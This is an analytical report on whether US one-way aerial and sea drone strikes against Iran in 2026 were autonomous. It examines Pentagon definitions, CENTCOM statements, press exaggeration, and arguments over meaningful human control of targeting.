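# Reported autonomous US drone strikes and the extent of human control over targeting

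## US strike drones and the meaning of "autonomous"

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human input. The United States has used several kinds of drone against Iran since February 2026, and press reports have called some of the strikes autonomous. The Pentagon says a person decided on each one. Some critics think the machines can already kill without human control. Others accept that people approved the strikes but doubt that the approval was meaningful. The dispute is partly about the word "autonomous", which can describe how a drone flies, how it finds objects, or how it selects what to attack.

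The United States opened the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, alongside Israel on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and by mid-July President Trump had declared it over, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*. The fighting had not ended by late November. Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* describes a 29 November attack on an uncrewed Iranian boat. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, suspected the boat of laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

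### Where the people sit

The familiar US strike drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, is remotely piloted. A crew on the ground flies it over a data link, watches its video and fires its missiles. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that such aircraft have little automation and that a person controls every use of their weapons.

A one-way attack drone carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reported that CENTCOM first used such drones in combat on the opening day of Epic Fury. The model was the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136. *Iran strike was Pentagon's 1st use of 1-way drones, CENTCOM says* (Beynon, 2026) put the price at about $35,000 each, compared with $30 million for a Reaper.

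Human involvement in one-way drone attacks varies with the type of drone. In the simplest arrangement, a crew loads coordinates before launch and then has nothing more to do. A drone used this way, which may cost $35,000, works like a slow, cheap cruise missile. A loitering munition instead flies around a set area searching for a target. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, notes that many of these reportedly need an operator's approval before they attack. The much smaller drones used in the war in Ukraine have a pilot who steers them into the target through a camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people on a typical mission with these drones, including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

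One-way sea drones are the newest US strike drones. American forces first used them in combat on 12 July 2026, when CENTCOM sent three Corsairs, uncrewed boats 24 feet long, against a maintenance facility for submarines and ships at the Bandar Abbas naval base. The manufacturer, Saronic, gives the Corsair a range of over 1,000 nautical miles and a payload of 1,000 pounds, and advertises its onboard AI. The Navy also uses the boats for other work, and a month earlier one had picked up the crew of a crashed Apache helicopter. Barrett's report of the attack leaves open whether anyone steered the boats to the target or whether they followed a route that sailors had set beforehand.

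### From finding to hitting

It helps to take a strike apart. The breakdown below is a simplified version of the tasks that Scharre and Horowitz list.

| Step | What happens | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something that may be a target | Yes. Software already combs through sensor feeds |
| Identify | Someone works out what the object is | Yes, with errors. Automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine |
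| Select | This object becomes the one to attack | Yes. A few weapons have done it for decades |
| Approve | A person with authority accepts the attack | No. A machine can go ahead without approval but cannot give it |
| Launch | The weapon leaves its rail, tube or deck | Yes. Some defensive systems fire by themselves, though a crew normally launches a drone |
| Fly | The weapon travels to the target area | Yes. This is ordinary |
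| Hit | The weapon homes in and detonates | Yes. Guided missiles have long done so |

Target selection and approval can happen before or after launch. When a crew sends a drone to fixed coordinates, both steps come before launch, perhaps hours before the explosion. With a loitering munition that waits for its operator, they happen during flight.

Calling the whole machine "autonomous" hides which tasks it does without human control. Scharre and Horowitz argue that the word means nothing unless the task is specified. Their example is a driverless car, which drives itself while a passenger still picks the destination. They also distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Toasters and landmines are both simple devices that work without human control once someone pushes the lever or lays the mine, but the mine matters because of the task people have handed over to it.

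The important steps for the argument about Iran are selecting and approving targets. A drone can take off, navigate and dive on its own without choosing whom or what to attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and campaigners describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon must wait for their approval before each attack. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks without approval while they watch and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

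The same weapon can be used under more than one of these arrangements. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

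On-the-loop weapons are common in defence against incoming fire. Scharre and Horowitz found that by 2015 at least 30 countries had systems that could shoot it down under human supervision, because the warning time was too short for a person to react. Out-of-the-loop attacks are much rarer. In a recent case, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and aimed for the propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. It missed, hit a wall and killed three people who were sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) recounts the attack, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation. Ukrainian investigators found a small commercial computer in the wreckage and no antenna, which is good evidence that nobody could have called the drone off.

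The phrase "in the loop" conflates approving an attack with being able to stop it. Most writers would say a human was in the loop when a drone strikes preloaded coordinates, because a person approved the target. But if the drone has no data link, nobody can intervene after launch, which may be an hour or more before the strike.

### What the Pentagon's definitions cover

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are the latest public ones.

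The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in its glossary. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator after someone has activated it. Engaging a target means carrying out the attack on it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

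The "loop" terms correspond closely, but not exactly, to the categories in the 2023 glossary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop, and treats supervised weapons as a separate category. In the glossary, however, supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, even though a person can stop them.

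A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The weapon may still find possible targets, track and identify them, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target at the end. It can therefore perform nearly every step in the table above except selecting and approving targets.

A fighter pilot using a fire-and-forget missile, for example, picks out an enemy aircraft, launches an AIM-120 at it and turns away. The missile's own radar seeker corrects its course as it closes in. Lipton (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that missiles of this sort generally cannot be recalled, and quoted Paul Scharre comparing them to a police dog that an officer sets on a suspect. In the final stretch, the missile homes in on whatever its seeker detects, and nobody checks that it is the right aircraft.

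The Pentagon still calls the missile semi-autonomous because of what the crew does beforehand. The glossary allows for homing weapons that rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view, or "acquisition basket", when the seeker switches on. If a pilot fires at a lone bomber over open sea, the bomber is the only target in the basket. The pilot has therefore selected the target, and the missile only homes in on it. The procedures make this outcome likely but not certain, and the missile could hit another aircraft that strayed into the basket.

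The label therefore depends on how people mean to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. The word "intended" in the definition has the same effect. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

Everyday usage is much looser, including inside the Pentagon. CENTCOM described LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously. Beynon wrote that, under Pentagon policy, "autonomous" need only mean that a weapon can operate without human involvement after someone has selected a target, which fairly describes the directive's *semi*-autonomous category. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities" in general, according to a memo of 30 November quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines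 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A headline about an autonomous strike may therefore mean only that the aircraft had no pilot.

### One drone, two orders

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft photographs an air-defence radar on a ridge. An officer studies the picture and approves an attack, and a crew loads the radar's coordinates into a one-way drone, which flies there and explodes. Few would dispute that the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person chose that particular radar. But the drone has only the coordinates to guide it, so if the radar's crew has driven away in the meantime, it will hit an empty ridge or whatever else has parked there.

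If the same drone had a seeker that recognises the signal of that model of radar, it could instead be ordered to fly to a square of land thirty kilometres on a side, circle over it, and attack any radar of that type that switches on. Nobody would know in advance which radar it would hit, or whether there were any to hit.

Weapons like this exist, including Israel's Harpy, which has targeted radars since the early 1990s. According to the think tank CEPA, it can stay over an area for up to nine hours and attack without human supervision. CNAS (2014), another think tank, called it the only weapon then in use that searched a wide area for targets, and said its technology was not especially sophisticated.

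Semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups" as well as individual targets, so the label for the second order depends on whether the radars in the square make up such a group. The Department of Defense describes a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. It excludes general classes and "a specific type of target", such as one model of tank. On a plain reading, "any radar of that type" describes a type of target, so a drone with that order is an autonomous weapon.

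But a small change of wording moves it back again. The officer could order an attack on the three radars of the battery that our aircraft saw in this valley at dawn. That is a discrete group, and a person has selected it. But the seeker cannot distinguish one battery's radars from another's. It will wait for a matching signal and dive on it, as it would have done under the broader order. The two cases differ only in the officer's belief that the valley holds no other radar of that model.

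The Pentagon already accepts a belief of this kind for the fire-and-forget missile, whose seeker searches a limited patch of sky near the end of a short flight. The directive sets no numerical limit on the size of the patch or the time between the operator's choice and the attack. Someone could therefore argue that even the thirty-kilometre square belongs in the semi-autonomous category, because intelligence had placed a single enemy brigade there and every radar in the square belonged to it. A critic would reply that the operator had still chosen a type of target, even if only within a marked area. The critic seems to have the better case if nobody has seen the radars. If someone saw them six hours ago, it is hard to say who is right, and the directive gives little help.

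Just Security illustrates the same point with tanks. Aerial reconnaissance spots a particular enemy formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article says that letting the swarm search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. It asks the Pentagon to specify how tightly bound a group has to be. It proposes sharper definitions and clearer guidance on which categories current systems fall into, rather than a wholesale rewrite.

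The request is reasonable, but the article slightly overstates the gap. The glossary explicitly excludes classes and types of target, which rules out very broad targets such as "any armored vehicle". The article treats this exclusion as only implied by the directive's examples. The open questions are narrower: how long a group still counts as one after its members move, and how sure an operator must be that nothing else in the area will match.

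CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them. The first radar order shows why someone might want that. If a targeting program, rather than an analyst, had found the radar on the ridge and put it at the top of a list, and the officer had accepted the entry after a glance, the directive would still class the drone as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. The more consequential automation would be the targeting program in the command post.

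Most weapons classified as autonomous need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous ones are exempt from that extra review. Outsiders can rarely check how the Pentagon has classified a given weapon, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, in the words of DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

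## What has been reported about US drone strikes since February 2026

As of early December 2026, no public report documents a US drone choosing its own target in combat. Two recent accounts of drones doing so come from the war in Ukraine. Staples, relaying the *New York Times*, wrote that the Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July appears to be the first documented case in that war of a fully autonomous weapon choosing what to hit. The other account has much weaker support. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed that someone had tested drones with full authority to select and kill targets. Kyiv had not confirmed the test when Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed it in August, and Ukraine officially says it fields no such weapons.

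The lack of a reported autonomous US strike is only weak evidence that none has occurred. CENTCOM has announced that its drones attacked Iran, roughly when, and in one instance what they hit. Its announcements do not cover how crews set the drones to find their targets, such as whether they loaded fixed coordinates or gave a drone an area to search. Without that information, an outsider could not tell an autonomous strike from an ordinary one.

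Most of the record consists of CENTCOM's press releases and social media posts. CENTCOM ran the attacks, so its statements are good evidence that drones took part in them, but they are poorer evidence of how well the drones performed because CENTCOM had an interest in advertising success. American reporters added some details from spokesmen and congressional hearings, and the Iranian military has also made claims.

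### LUCAS from February to April

The first report came on 28 February, when CENTCOM announced in *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) that its Task Force Scorpion Strike had "employed low-cost one-way attack drones for the first time in combat". CENTCOM had set up the drone squadron the previous December, with special operations personnel in charge.

CENTCOM's statement mentioned the drones in only one sentence. CENTCOM listed the kinds of targets that US and partner forces had struck, including Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, launch sites and military airfields, but the list covered the whole assault, most of which other weapons may have carried out. It did not say which targets the drones had attacked, how many drones had flown or whether any had hit. In a post on X, which FlightGlobal quoted, it added only that the drones were "delivering American-made retribution".

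On 4 March a reporter at a Pentagon briefing asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether "any so-called fully autonomous weapons or other AI tools" were in use in the campaign. According to the Pentagon's transcript, Hegseth replied that "we've got a lot of autonomous systems". He then broke off, mentioned drones and other systems with "smart AI aspects to them", and said there was a lot he couldn't talk about there.

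The transcript is official, so there is little doubt about the wording, but the meaning is less certain. The reporter had asked about fully autonomous weapons and any other AI tool together, so even a simple yes would not have shown which Hegseth meant. "Autonomous systems" is also a much broader term than "autonomous weapons" and could include a patrol boat that steers itself. Hegseth neither confirmed nor denied that the United States was using fully autonomous weapons.

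Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of CENTCOM, was more willing to discuss LUCAS when he briefed Congress that week. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 12 March that he called the drones "indispensable" and said that the United States had taken an Iranian design, rebuilt it, "and we're shooting it at the Iranians". The present tense hints that the attacks continued after the first day but does not establish it. In *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war*, DefenseScoop noted that a CENTCOM spokesperson had told it in early March only that the drones "remain ready for employment".

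The Washington Times also wrote that LUCAS can complete its route even if jammed and "can carry out a potentially lethal strike without human oversight". It cited no source for this. The claim is about the drone's capability, which is clearer in another version of the story, where the wording is "has the capability to carry out". The paper did not report that any LUCAS had carried out such a strike over Iran.

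The claim may mean only that jamming cuts the data link, the drone carries on to the coordinates its crew loaded before launch, and nobody is watching when it explodes. That is a strike without human oversight, at least at the end, but a cruise missile can do the same. The claim could also mean, more alarmingly, that LUCAS can decide for itself what to attack. Nothing else in the article supports that reading, and Lauren Kahn, one of the people interviewed for it, disputes it. Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who helped write the Pentagon's 2023 directive, said of LUCAS that "it is not an autonomous weapon system", although parts of its operation are autonomous. She regards guidance that keeps working under jamming as a narrow function, comparable to automatic modes that air-defence systems have had for decades.

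At a congressional hearing the week before, lawmakers pressed Major General Steve Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, on how LUCAS uses AI. Marks said he would have to answer in a classified setting. His response fits either reading, since the military would also have reason to keep its anti-jamming methods secret. Cooper was saying publicly that people keep the final decision on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026).

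The claim about human oversight is the worst-sourced of the claims reported in the spring, even though an established newspaper published it. It may well be true in the modest sense, but it is very weak evidence that a LUCAS chose a target.

On 7 April, CENTCOM said on X that it had launched more one-way drones at Iran overnight, but did not name the model. Its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, then told DefenseScoop that the attack had included LUCAS drones. He did not disclose how many were used, what types of targets they struck or where they took off. His confirmation is solid evidence that US forces used LUCAS again, but it does not show who or what selected the targets.

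The "hundreds" of drones in the DefenseScoop headline are Cooper's count of uncrewed craft in the air, on and under the sea and on the ground, in defensive as well as offensive roles. He did not say that hundreds of drones, LUCAS or otherwise, had attacked Iran.

### Reapers over Iran

A "drone strike" on Iran can also mean an attack by a remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March that Reapers were collecting intelligence and destroying missile launchers (*MQ-9s Over Iran*). CENTCOM confirmed that the aircraft were taking part but declined to discuss their role, so the magazine relied on unnamed people familiar with the operations and on combat footage that CENTCOM had released.

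Much of that footage appears to come from the Reapers' own cameras. Some clips show the weapon destroying a moving launcher. Others show what look like Hellfire missiles striking parked aircraft, and in some a Reaper seems to mark a target with a laser for another aircraft's bomb.

Outsiders therefore know far more about these attacks than about the LUCAS ones. They can see some of what the crew saw, and they know the crew had the target on a screen during the flight. For the LUCAS attacks of February and April, CENTCOM did not even say what the drones had hit. Houston Cantwell, a retired general and former MQ-9 pilot, told the magazine that a Reaper's crew can call in other aircraft, or fire the drone's own missile if none are available. The operators make that choice as the situation develops, and nobody disputes that they are involved, though they may choose badly.

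Reapers appear to have been a large part of the air war, judging by how many have been lost. The magazine's sources said about ten had been lost by 11 March. In *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, DeCamp (2026) reported that at least 45 had been lost by October.

Readers cannot always tell which kind of drone an official means. In a release of 14 July, CENTCOM (2026) wrote that fighter aircraft, drones and naval vessels had "launched precision munitions" at targets near the Strait of Hormuz. A one-way drone is itself the munition, so the phrase fits Reapers better, but CENTCOM did not name the drone model. Any count of one-way attacks based on press releases would therefore involve guesswork.

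### The sea drones of July

When the Pentagon first acknowledged using uncrewed boats in the Iran campaign, it mentioned only patrols. Marine Link's *US drone boats are unmanned and deployed in conflict with Iran* (2026) reported in March that this was the first time Washington had confirmed using such vessels in a conflict. The boats could also carry out surveillance and one-way attacks.

On 12 July, CENTCOM (2026) announced strikes on dozens of targets, including air defences, coastal radars and small boats. It said it had used one-way aerial drones and, "for the first time", one-way sea drones, but did not give the model or number of either.

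The phrase "for the first time" applied only to the sea drones, but it seems to have caused confusion. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, published Prentis's *The American Shahed* (2026) under a headline announcing the first US attack on Iran with one-way drones, although CENTCOM had already announced the first such attack in February.

The next day CENTCOM identified the boats as three Corsairs and published a video of the attack on the Bandar Abbas naval base (CENTCOM, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran*, 2026). Saronic confirmed that its boats had taken part and said it was "proud that our technology supported this mission" (Schogol, *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*, 2026).

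According to The Aviationist (2026), the 25-second video combines footage from an aircraft overhead with a view from one of the boats as it approaches the pier. Observers have identified the object in front of the boat as a Ghadir-class midget submarine on a maintenance gantry. An open-source analyst matched the footage to a location deep inside the base. This is better evidence than a press release alone, because people outside the US government could check where the boats had gone.

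The video stops immediately after the explosions, so it does not show how much damage they did. CENTCOM is the only source for the claim that the attack degraded Iran's ability to threaten commercial shipping.

The boat blew up, so it must have transmitted its onboard video before the explosion. Someone receiving the video may have been able to steer the boat or call off the attack, but a video link does not prove that anyone could or did. CENTCOM did not address this in its announcement.

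It was not entirely clear who had sent the boats. The Navy's Task Force 59 in Bahrain operates and tests uncrewed vessels, and one of its Corsairs had rescued the Apache crew in June. But a defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM had run the Bandar Abbas attack directly. A month later CENTCOM (2026) credited Scorpion Strike with the July attacks on Iranian ports. In the same release it announced a larger unit, Task Force Falcon Strike, in which regional partners will operate one-way drones alongside Americans. If partners join, identifying who controlled a drone may also involve establishing the operator's nationality.

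CENTCOM gave a number and a specific target for the sea drones, but not for any of the aerial attacks listed here.

| Date (2026) | One-way drones | Number | Targets | How crews set the drones | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | LUCAS | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from a list for the whole assault | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Night of 6–7 April | LUCAS, possibly with others | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
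| 12 July | Aerial drones of an unnamed model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from a list for the whole wave | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 12 July | Corsair sea drones | Three | Submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas | Undisclosed | CENTCOM says all three hit the port. The extent of the damage is unknown |

### What Iran says it shot down

Iran's military has said at least three times that it shot down a LUCAS drone. The first claim came on 13 July, just after CENTCOM announced the use of one-way aerial drones. The Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, in *Иран сообщил о перехвате БПЛА LUCAS* (2026) ("Iran reports interception of LUCAS drone"), described a video that supposedly showed the interception. On 25 October the Iranian army said it had shot down another over Bandar Abbas, and state broadcaster Press TV published a photograph that it said showed the wreckage. DeCamp noted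 that the United States had neither confirmed a loss nor responded to the claim.

The latest claim dates from 23 November, when the Iranian army's public relations office said air defences developed in Iran had shot down a US LUCAS drone over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Press TV's *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

The July claim is the easiest to believe because CENTCOM had said that one-way aerial drones were in action. The later two claims come from Iran's military and state broadcaster, which have as much interest in publicizing shoot-downs as CENTCOM has in publicizing hits. Photographs of wreckage are less helpful than usual because LUCAS is a copy of an Iranian drone. Although the American design is lighter, a broken piece of one could be mistaken for a piece of the other.

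If the claims are true, LUCAS drones were flying near Iran well after the July strikes, but the claims don't show how the drones were going to find their targets. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned how targets were found there by examining the electronics in the wreckage, whereas DeCamp mentions only a photograph.

### How the wording grew stronger

When CENTCOM introduced LUCAS almost three months before the war, it wrote in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) that the drones "have an extensive range and are designed to operate autonomously". CENTCOM did not specify which tasks the drones would perform autonomously. It probably meant flight, because the phrase appears between the drones' range and the ways of launching them.

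Chomsky wrote in *U.S. Central Command establishes Task Force Scorpion Strike*, on a defence trade site, that the drones "can fly autonomously". *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025), in Small Wars Journal, called them "largely autonomous drones", which applies "autonomous" to the whole machine rather than only to its flight.

When CENTCOM announced the first combat use on 28 February, it left the word "autonomous" out of its release. Simkins opened by saying that CENTCOM officials had confirmed the combat debut of an "autonomous kamikaze drone", so a reader could easily suppose that the officials had used the adjective that day. Beynon, writing on the same day, was more careful, attributing the December phrase to CENTCOM and cautioning that a person might still have designated the target.

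A few days later Fortune (2026) interviewed Amir Husain, the co-author of a book on AI in warfare, and paraphrased him as describing drones that "must operate without human guidance when signals are jammed". Coverage now mentioned drones operating without human guidance, but only when jamming forced them to. In the Washington Times sentence of 12 March, jamming relates only to the drone's ability to finish its route, and the strike "without human oversight" is unconditional.

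Hegseth's remark changed in a similar way. *US–Iran–Israel War*, an agency story published by the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal, carried the headline "Pentagon Confirms AI-Driven Warfare". The agency's text tidied up Hegseth's false start and left out the reporter's question, so readers could not see that he had been answering, or avoiding, a question about fully autonomous weapons. It did say that he had declined to give details. The newspaper's staff wrote only the headline, which is the strongest claim in the article.

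The boldest version, Abbaszadeh's *Who Pulls The Trigger?*, appeared in a student publication at Seton Hall University in New Jersey. It described a $35,000 autonomous drone that flew over the Persian Gulf in late February and hit its target with "no last-second confirmation from a commander". Abbaszadeh described a strike as having happened, whereas CENTCOM had described what the drone was designed to do and the Washington Times what it could do.

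He cited no source for this, and CENTCOM had not said that a LUCAS hit its target on the first day or how its commanders approved the attack. The sentence could still be literally accurate, because if an officer approved fixed coordinates before launch, there would be no last-second confirmation. But a reader would probably think that no commander had approved the target at all.

The same article then discusses AI targeting software and the strike on a school in Minab. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the Minab strike as a missile strike, so it is not an example of an autonomous drone strike.

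Several of these writers could have started from CENTCOM's December phrase and changed it independently rather than copying one another, and the weaker wording never disappeared. The language could also, in principle, have grown stronger because reporters were learning more. In that case, one would expect the bolder accounts to cite an official, a document or wreckage, but neither the Washington Times sentence nor Abbaszadeh's description does. Counting all these articles as separate confirmations would be a mistake.

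Fair Observer presented LUCAS as a sign of a future of "cheap, mass-produced and AI-guided drones". "AI-guided" is no clearer than "autonomous".

Some sources also described the sea drones as autonomous. CENTCOM called them "unmanned" and "one-way attack" drones in its July announcements, while Saronic markets the Corsair as an autonomous surface vessel. The Aviationist wrote that the video showed the three boats "independently approaching" the base, which might mean without human control or that they came in separately. Siegel, in *CENTCOM Debuts One-Way Attack Sea Drone Against Iranian Targets*, wrote that US forces had used "autonomous maritime strike capabilities". Siegel also wrote that the military had not disclosed which system it used, but CENTCOM had already named the Corsair. The article cites a story from 29 July, more than two weeks after CENTCOM did so.

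## Three accounts of who controlled the strikes

Outsiders do not know how crews set the drones, so they cannot settle the argument from the strikes alone. Critics fear weapons beyond human control, officials say that a person decided, and sceptics doubt that the person's approval meant much. All three groups argue from what the weapons can do, what Pentagon policy allows and how officers behave under pressure.

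### Weapons that can kill without human control

Part of the case for alarm comes from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published in March by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes the dispute but does not mention LUCAS. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February, the day before Epic Fury began, the Pentagon rejected those limits, and Hegseth told officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI, a competitor, agreed that the military could put its products to "any lawful use".

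Human Rights Watch concluded that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons. This inference has some force because the Pentagon chose to lose Anthropic as a supplier rather than promise that a person would select every target. It would have given up little by making that promise if it already intended to keep it. But it may have objected to a company setting any terms at all.

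The group also said a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Directive 3000.09 still contained that requirement, so the memo may have changed the Pentagon's priorities more than its rules.

Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to have difficulty distinguishing civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot detect subtle signs of a person's intent. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war.

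Human Rights Watch warned of a slide towards autonomous killing, and the essayist Rebecca Gordon thinks the United States is nearly there. In *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New*, Gordon (2022) imagined a military that buys a million disposable drones, each the size of a deck of cards, and programs them to hunt people who match a certain "signature". In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), she wrote that the time to constrain such weapons had run out. She named the United States and Israel among the countries that had begun deploying "close-to-completely autonomous weapons systems". In her view, AI had effectively removed human decisions from the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

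Gordon's example of a drone that selected its own target is the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can find on resale markets. If Russia can build such a weapon around a resold computer, the United States can presumably build one too.

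For the United States, a longer version of her essay, ZNetwork's *Escape Velocity*, instead quotes Avner Gvaryahu, an Israeli academic and former soldier, who wrote that US forces relied on AI to generate and rank the thousand targets they struck on the first day. Gvaryahu conceded that nobody knew whether AI had been directly involved in the strike on the school in Minab, but he still held that the school "was selected by a system that algorithmic targeting built".

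None of this describes a drone choosing a target. Gordon's claim depends on the word "effectively", because in her view a person who approves a machine's list with little scrutiny is no longer making the decision. She is open about this when she discusses Lavender, an Israeli program that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. She writes that it left a human in the loop, "although just barely", because officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name.

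Some writers dropped the qualification. Days into the war, The New Republic's *Who’s Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* linked the Minab explosion to "autonomous bombs", while acknowledging that nobody yet knew whether the weapon was Israeli or American.

### Kelly's question and Marks's answer

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and Navy combat veteran, has been more cautious. He asked the Pentagon whether any drone was allowed to choose its own target, without claiming that any had done so.

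The exchange took place on 5 March, at the hearing where Major General Marks declined to discuss LUCAS in public. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) is the official record. The drones were apparently in heavy use by then. Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said in his opening statement that the US campaign alongside Israel had included "hundreds of one-way attack drones", a figure that does not appear in CENTCOM's announcements.

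Kelly began with the LUCAS drones, which he said had documented "autonomous anti-jamming" and, he believed, some ability to swarm. He asked whether AI was assisting with targeting decisions in the campaign. Marks replied that he was familiar with the system but could not discuss it in great depth in an open hearing, and he offered a classified briefing. Kelly said this made his next question rather irrelevant. He had meant to ask who had validated the systems and how closely people oversee a drone when it picks or confirms its target.

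Kelly then said that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that does not necessarily mean that a person is involved when a weapon selects or attacks a target. He asked whether a human has to make the final decision to strike when a drone identifies and confirms a target, or whether the system can carry out the attack by itself once someone has activated it. Marks could have answered this general question without revealing anything about LUCAS.

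Marks answered only that any system the department procures, and any commander who deploys one, has to comply with the law of armed conflict, "just like any weapon system".

Marks did not say whether a human must make the final decision. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, but governments disagree about whether it requires a person to decide on each attack. Kelly replied that he was "not sure that the law of armed conflict has dealt with this issue" and that Congress should create a framework.

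The Washington Times attributed that reply to Marks, which made it look as though the Pentagon's witness doubted that the law was adequate. The official transcript and *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, both show that the words are Kelly's. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly later added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill.

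Kelly's question suggests a better argument than Gordon's, because it needs no example of an autonomous US strike. The technology to let a drone choose its target exists and is cheap. Pentagon policy does not forbid its use. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said of Directive 3000.09 that "there is nothing in that document that prohibits" lethal autonomous weapons, though he added that it does impose significant constraints. The Pentagon fell out with a supplier rather than accept a contractual ban. When a senator asked directly whether a human has to make the final decision, a general did not answer the question.

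If all four points are right, the public has no guarantee that a person decides. This conclusion is weaker than Gordon's and much easier to defend.

### A person decided on every strike

An unnamed Defense Department official gave the Pentagon's position in a statement to NOTUS. The official said department policy includes "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that an operator had always been in the loop when US forces used autonomous capabilities. The official also said responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully lay with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

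Admiral Cooper spoke more specifically about the war in a video that CENTCOM released in March. He said AI tools could cut work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when to shoot (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

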